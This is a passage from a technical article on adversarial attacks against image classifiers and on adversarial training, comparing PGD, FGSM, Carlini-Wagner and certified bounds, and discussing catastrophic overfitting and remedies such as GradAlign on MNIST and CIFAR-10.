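BIM and PGD perform almost equally well, better than Carlini-Wagner on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. (BIM found adversarial examples for only 92% of the CIFAR-10 images, probably because its 5,000 steps of 0.00001 cannot add up to more than 0.05.) Seven attacks were tested: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, a boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues, and random noise. Taking the best result for each image cuts the error to less than half that of any of the first four alone. Even with much shorter runs of most attacks, the best results were only 4.7% farther from the original image than the nearest adversarial example on MNIST,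 and 2.0% farther on CIFAR-10, so using different attacks helped more than running them for more steps.

The combined error was larger on the PGD-trained network than on the ordinary one for all six architectures. For one MNIST architecture, it was 8.8% on the PGD-trained network and 4.5% on the ordinary one. The attacks were therefore less accurate on the PGD-trained networks, whose robustness an evaluator would most want to measure.

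The results may also make the attacks look better than they are, because Marro and Lombardi had to leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver could not prove its answer optimal. They found that the attack distances predicted the exact ones almost perfectly, so a simple linear correction could remove much of the error. But fitting that correction requires exact distances, which are unavailable for large networks.

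### Bounds from the other side

When an exact solution takes too long, a verifier can compute an upper bound $\overline m$ on the margin instead. Together with the perturbation $\hat\delta$ from an attack, it encloses the true maximum:

$$m(x+\hat\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} m(x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \overline m.$$

If $\overline m$ is negative, no adversarial example exists in the ball. If it is positive and the attack has failed, an adversarial example may or may not exist.

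The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on each quantity in the network, layer by layer. In the two-variable problem, the margin was $-2 + u + 0.5v - 2uv$, with $u$ and $v$ between −1 and 1. The last three terms can be at most 1, 0.5 and 2, which gives a bound of 1.5. The true maximum is 0.5, and the trapped PGD run found −0.5. The bound is too high because reaching it would require $u$ and $v$ both to be 1 while their product is −1.

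A smaller ball makes the bound tighter. Here the bound proves the model safe up to 5.5 levels, but the model is safe at every budget below 7.1 levels, the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Tighter methods start from the mixed-integer constraints and let each switch $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Suppose a unit's input $x$ ranges from −1 to 3. At $x=1$ its true output is 1, but the relaxed constraints allow any output from 1 to 1.5. These errors build up from layer to layer.

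*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, on ten MNIST images, the certified distances were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Loose certified bounds probably caused most of this gap. On the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly, the best certified $\ell_\infty$ distance was less than half the true minimum, whereas in Marro and Lombardi's MNIST tests, PGD's distance exceeded the true minimum by an average of 11%.

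### Where the two sides meet

Training a network to have tight bounds can almost close the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST model that Huan Zhang's group published in 2020, and 93.96% of test images were still classified correctly at a budget of 0.3. A certificate guarantees at least 93.32% accuracy against any attack within that budget, so AutoAttack missed at most 64 of the 10,000 images.

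Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma ran AutoAttack and a modern verifier on the same seven-layer networks (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). The verifier computes linear bounds and splits uncertain units into cases when the bounds are too loose. For each budget, they trained one network on PGD perturbations, then trained a second to imitate the first network's predictions while keeping the interval bounds tight.

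| Dataset | Budget | PGD training, after AutoAttack | Certified training, after AutoAttack | Certified training, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On the networks with certified training, AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy by at most 3.3 points, and by less than a point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But the guarantee comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, which was 53.69% at that budget, compared with 73.55% for the PGD-trained network.

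For the PGD-trained networks, the verifier did not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so Melis and colleagues list the networks' certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten images are too few to establish that figure, since the verifier would fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time even if certified accuracy were 25%. The verifier provides no useful lower bound for these networks, so the 41.99% accuracy that AutoAttack measures on CIFAR-10 could be almost equal to the true robust accuracy or much higher.

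The gap is even wider for the strongest defences. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a figure based on attacks rather than proof. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy at the same perturbation limit is 40.39%, from a network whose architecture limits how fast its output can change. The 35-point difference doesn't measure AutoAttack's error, because the two figures come from different networks.

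### Can an attack's path reveal robustness?

Without a certificate, an evaluator might look for clues in the attack's path, such as a loss that rises smoothly and then levels off. The August 2026 study *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tested whether such clues indicate how robust a model is. It used three copies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, the study recorded the loss, the similarity of successive gradients and the step at which the prediction first changed.

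It concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the two adversarially trained networks ended with similar mean losses (0.388 and 0.440) but very different robust accuracies (8.35% and 68.24%). However, the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, and the accuracies from attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, PGD left the two networks with similar accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect their loss curves to be similar.

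The gradients are better evidence for the study's general point. At the first step, the mean cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet the two were almost equally robust at that test's budget, so a steady gradient is a poor indicator of how robust a model is.

According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the step at which the prediction first changes separates the networks most clearly. But the share of images whose prediction stays the same through all 20 steps is an estimate of robust accuracy, so this measure is hardly independent evidence. It also fails when PGD misses an adversarial example, as in the two-variable problem, where the prediction never changed during the run that ended at the wrong corner.

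## Which of these attacks can be used inside adversarial training?

An attack that falls short of the true maximum overstates the robustness of a finished model. During training it can also shape the model, because the weights adapt to whatever inputs the attack finds. Adversarial training repeats three steps for each batch of training images:

1. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image in the batch.
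2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images.
3. Move the weights a small step against that gradient and discard the perturbations.

Adversarial training has to attack each image again in every epoch (a full pass through the training set), because the weights have changed since the previous epoch. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts per image during training, since each epoch already uses a new random start.

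The second step treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which training can ignore this dependence.

### Danskin's theorem

For one image, write the worst loss in the ball as a function of the weights:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Suppose that $\mathcal{S}$ is closed and bounded, as the epsilon ball is, and that the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, the theorem gives

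$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

For the loss $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, with the perturbation $\delta$ between −1 and 1, the attacker's best choice at $\theta = 0.6$ is $\delta = 0.6$, which gives a loss of 0.18. If $\theta$ rises to 0.61 and the perturbation stays the same, the loss rises by 0.006. If the attacker also adjusts the perturbation to 0.61, the loss rises by 0.00605. Near a maximum, a small adjustment to the perturbation adds almost nothing to the loss, so the gradient with respect to $\theta$ can be computed with the perturbation held fixed.

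When several perturbations tie for the maximum, $\phi$ can have a kink. Its rate of change in a direction $h$ is then the largest rate among the tied perturbations $\mathcal{S}^*$:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Mądry and colleagues concluded that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, training can use the gradient at any one of them. They argued that a small step against that gradient lowers the highest loss, unless the gradient is zero.

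### The objection of Latorre and colleagues

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves that conclusion with a counterexample. The loss is $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. At $\theta = 0$ every perturbation is a maximiser, because they all give a loss of 0. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1 and training lowers $\theta$. But the worst loss is $|\theta|$, which is already at its minimum, so a step of any size raises it. The original proof shows that the worst loss rises along the gradient, but it doesn't follow that the loss falls in the opposite direction, because at a kink it can rise in both.

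The same thing can happen even when a better direction exists. Suppose two adversarial examples of one image have equal losses, with weight gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A step against the first gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the worst loss goes up. One third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second is $(0,1)$, and a step against it lowers both losses.

Latorre and colleagues' alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for such mixtures. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it takes a finite set of adversarial examples for each input and finds the best combination of their gradients.

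Exact ties should be rare. For a smooth loss, $\phi$ has a gradient at almost every setting of the weights, and there every maximiser gives that gradient. Near-ties are a more realistic problem, since PGD runs from different starting points tend to end at different perturbations with similar losses. Lowering the highest peak in the loss brings it level with the next, and a training step of ordinary size can then raise another peak.

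Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training on CIFAR-10 and was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why. Their objection removes a theoretical guarantee, but it has given practitioners little reason to abandon PGD training.

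### ReLU units and approximate maximisers

The theorem's smoothness assumption also fails, because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues reply that the points where this happens have measure zero, so training should almost never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general theorem that allows non-smooth losses but still requires a true maximiser. A perturbation that does not maximise the loss can give a weight gradient of zero, which stops training even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

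PGD usually finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region inside the ball, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. This justifies training against the perturbations that PGD finds, apart from the problem with ties, but gives no guarantee for the rest of the ball. Their main evidence is that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes a similar view, that the theorem does not strictly apply but the method generally works.

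### What each attack costs during training

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image for each update of the weights. FGSM adds one of each, so training with it takes two forward-backward passes. The 7-step PGD that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 takes eight, seven for the attack and one for the weight update. BIM needs the same number of passes as PGD for the same number of steps.

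Measured times match these counts closely. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed an epoch on CIFAR-10 at 25 seconds for FGSM training and 105 for 7-step PGD training. An epoch of "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method by Shafahi and colleagues, took 13 seconds, about as long as ordinary training. The "free" method computes the gradients for both the image and the weights in one backward pass, updates both, and repeats this several times on the same batch.

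The full Carlini-Wagner attack requires far too much computation for adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 30 epochs require 1.5 million attacks. At 200,000 gradients per attack, the number used in the original comparison of objectives, the attacks would take 300 billion gradients with just one target class per image. Seven-step PGD needs 10.5 million. Szegedy's group had the same problem with L-BFGS, and Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM partly as a way to make adversarial training practical. Even DDN, with about 100 iterations, would take about 14 times as many gradients as seven-step PGD.

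The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimizes the size of the perturbation, whereas adversarial training needs to maximize the loss within a fixed ball. The attack stops near the decision boundary, where the loss may be far below the maximum in the ball. If the boundary lies outside the ball, the attack returns a perturbation larger than those the model is trained to resist. PGD with the CW loss avoids both problems and takes no more computation than PGD with cross-entropy.

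The Square Attack does not use gradients, even though they are always available during training. At 5,000 queries per image, 30 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 would take 7.5 billion forward passes. The attack is more useful for checking the finished model for gradient masking.

### FGSM training and label leaking

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of two losses, one on the original image and one on its FGSM version:

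$$\tfrac12 L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12 L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big).$$

On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.25$, adversarial training with FGSM reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

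These tests used the same one-step attack as the training. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that testing this way can produce absurd results. The table gives the accuracy of two Inception v3 networks trained and tested this way, with budgets in intensity levels.

| Attack in training and testing | No attack | $\epsilon=2$ | $\epsilon=4$ | $\epsilon=8$ | $\epsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
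| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, an effect Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. For example, with a linear model and two classes, $y=\pm1$, the perturbation is $-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. A network that recognises the pattern $\mathrm{sign}(w)$ can infer the label from whether the pattern was added or subtracted. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

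Avoiding label leaking did not make one-step training work against stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues took a network trained on single steps towards the least likely class and tested it with the iterative version of that attack. At a budget of 8 levels, the network classified 3.0% of images correctly, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Under BIM it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, with 23.5% correct compared with 26.4%. They also tried training on iterative examples but saw no improvement, and suggested that such training might need much larger models.

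Mądry and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a smaller and a wider network:

| Network and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Smaller, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% |
| Wider, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wider, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% |

The wider FGSM-trained network was 95.1% accurate on FGSM images computed from its own gradients, but only 53.7% accurate on those computed from an ordinary network's gradients. Such a gap suggests gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues note that at smaller budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

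### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works at first and then fails suddenly, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average loss PGD reached was never more than 5% above FGSM's.

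They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big).$$

The cosine similarity between the loss gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the ball is 1 if the loss is linear there, and FGSM then finds the exact worst case. During the collapse of FGSM training, this similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image was almost no help in predicting the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

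The two-variable problem shows why training can't repair this. FGSM moved to the corner $(1,1)$, where the cross-entropy is 0.08, compared with 0.13 at the original image and 0.97 at the true maximum. Training on the FGSM point would therefore barely change the loss at the adversarial corner. A network can reduce its FGSM training loss by becoming robust, or by curving the loss so that the single step ends at a point where the loss is low. After the collapse, training does the latter, and FGSM no longer produces the examples that would correct it.

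Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many ReLU units on or off and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

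### Starting from a random point

Wong and colleagues started each FGSM step from a random point in the ball, then projected the result back into the ball. They tested the trained networks using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with training times on one graphics card.

| Training attack | No attack | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
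| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| "Free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

All these runs used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, both of which shorten training considerably. Wong and colleagues checked for a collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images, which takes little enough compute to do after every epoch.

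In "Fast is better than free" (2020), Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, they based this partly on a comparison with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported in 2017 for a different network under a weaker attack. In their own runs, PGD training was 4.6 points better but took almost six times as long. The evidence is stronger on MNIST, where they computed the exact robust accuracy of small networks at a perturbation budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD training, so the FGSM result cannot come from gradient masking.

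Adversarial training can work without the variety that a random start adds to FGSM's perturbations. Wong and colleagues suggested that this variety is why the random start helps, because plain FGSM only produces perturbations at the corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

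They propose instead that the random start makes perturbations shorter. For an image with $d$ colour values and a step size $\alpha$ of at most $2\epsilon$, the expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 10, the formula gives the squared length of a perturbation that changes every value by about 7 levels. A step of 16 levels gives the full length $\epsilon\sqrt d$. A linear approximation is more accurate over the shorter distance, and training collapsed with a step of 16 in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

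With early stopping in both runs, FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The remedy fails at larger budgets because the perturbations still grow with the budget. On CIFAR-10 it worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%.

Researchers have since looked for better step sizes and starting points. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also found that FGSM training with a step of 4/255 does not collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) replaces random starting points with ones based on earlier perturbations. Starting points chosen for each image can make the trained model more robust, but the training program has to store them. At one byte per colour value, that takes about 150 megabytes for CIFAR-10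 and about 190 gigabytes for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a direct remedy, GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients in the ball disagree:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big).$$

The GradAlign penalty keeps the loss close to linear within the ball, so FGSM still approximates the worst-case input well. With GradAlign, training did not collapse even at a perturbation budget of 32/255, although a model trained at that budget is too inaccurate to be useful. The penalty makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating through a gradient.

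The next table compares methods that each trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs without early stopping. Accuracy is measured under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, at the perturbation budget used in training. Compute is given in passes per update, where one pass means forward and backward, and GradAlign's figure comes from its running time.

| Training attack | Cost | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
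| FGSM | 2 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | About 6 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, two-step PGD gives slightly better robustness than GradAlign with about half the compute. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where two-step PGD has a low average because it collapsed in some runs. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD raised that average to 29.80%.

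The figures at 16/255 are probably too high. Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign model's accuracy fell from 28.88% to 20.56%, a drop of more than 8 points, compared with 3 points at 8/255. This suggests that PGD overstates robustness much more at 16/255, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the two drops as the same tendency.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, FGSM with a random start already collapsed at 8/255. GradAlign reached 42.08% there, 10 points below ten-step PGD. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, while the version with a random start collapsed at 6/255, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

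### Does a stronger attack still give a more robust model?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing random-start FGSM with two-step PGD gains 3.3 points and takes 50% more computation. Going from two steps to ten gains another 1.6 points but takes almost four times as many passes. Extra steps help more at larger perturbation budgets, where the loss curves more within the ball.

FGSM training saves less total time than its faster updates suggest, because it needs more epochs. To reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues needed 15 epochs (6.3 minutes) with FGSM and 10 epochs (17.5 minutes) with 7-step PGD. FGSM was therefore 2.8 times faster overall, although each update was 4 times faster. Both times are short on a dataset this small, so single-step training is mainly attractive for large models and large images.

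The attack's starting point and step size can matter as much as the number of steps. With steps of half the perturbation budget, training with two-step PGD gave 48.43% robust accuracy when the attack started from the original image, as BIM does, and 45.06% when it started from a random point. With steps of the full budget, the random start gave 48.07%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that a random start needs larger steps. Two short steps from a random point can leave many colour values well inside their limits.

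A small network can also fail to learn when trained against a stronger attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training.

Even a strong attack does not prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images falls as training continues. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual and leaves the model robust on its training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw slight robust overfitting with GradAlign, which had prevented catastrophic overfitting.

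Robey and colleagues connect robust overfitting to the choice of loss. In their method, BETA, the attack maximises the margin against each wrong class separately and keeps the best result, while the weights still minimise cross-entropy. In their experiments, models trained against ten-step PGD showed robust overfitting, but models trained with ten-step BETA did not. On CIFAR-10, BETA runs nine attacks per image, so each update needs 90 attack gradients per image instead of ten.

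Multi-step attacks are still used in 2026, for example by Melis and colleagues. But stronger attacks during training probably explain little of the progress since 2017. At 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is 31 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the network of Mądry and colleagues, while training with two PGD steps instead of ten changed the result by less than two points. Larger networks and more training data are more likely causes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted in 2020 that only semi-supervised methods, which add unlabelled images, had improved on standard PGD training.
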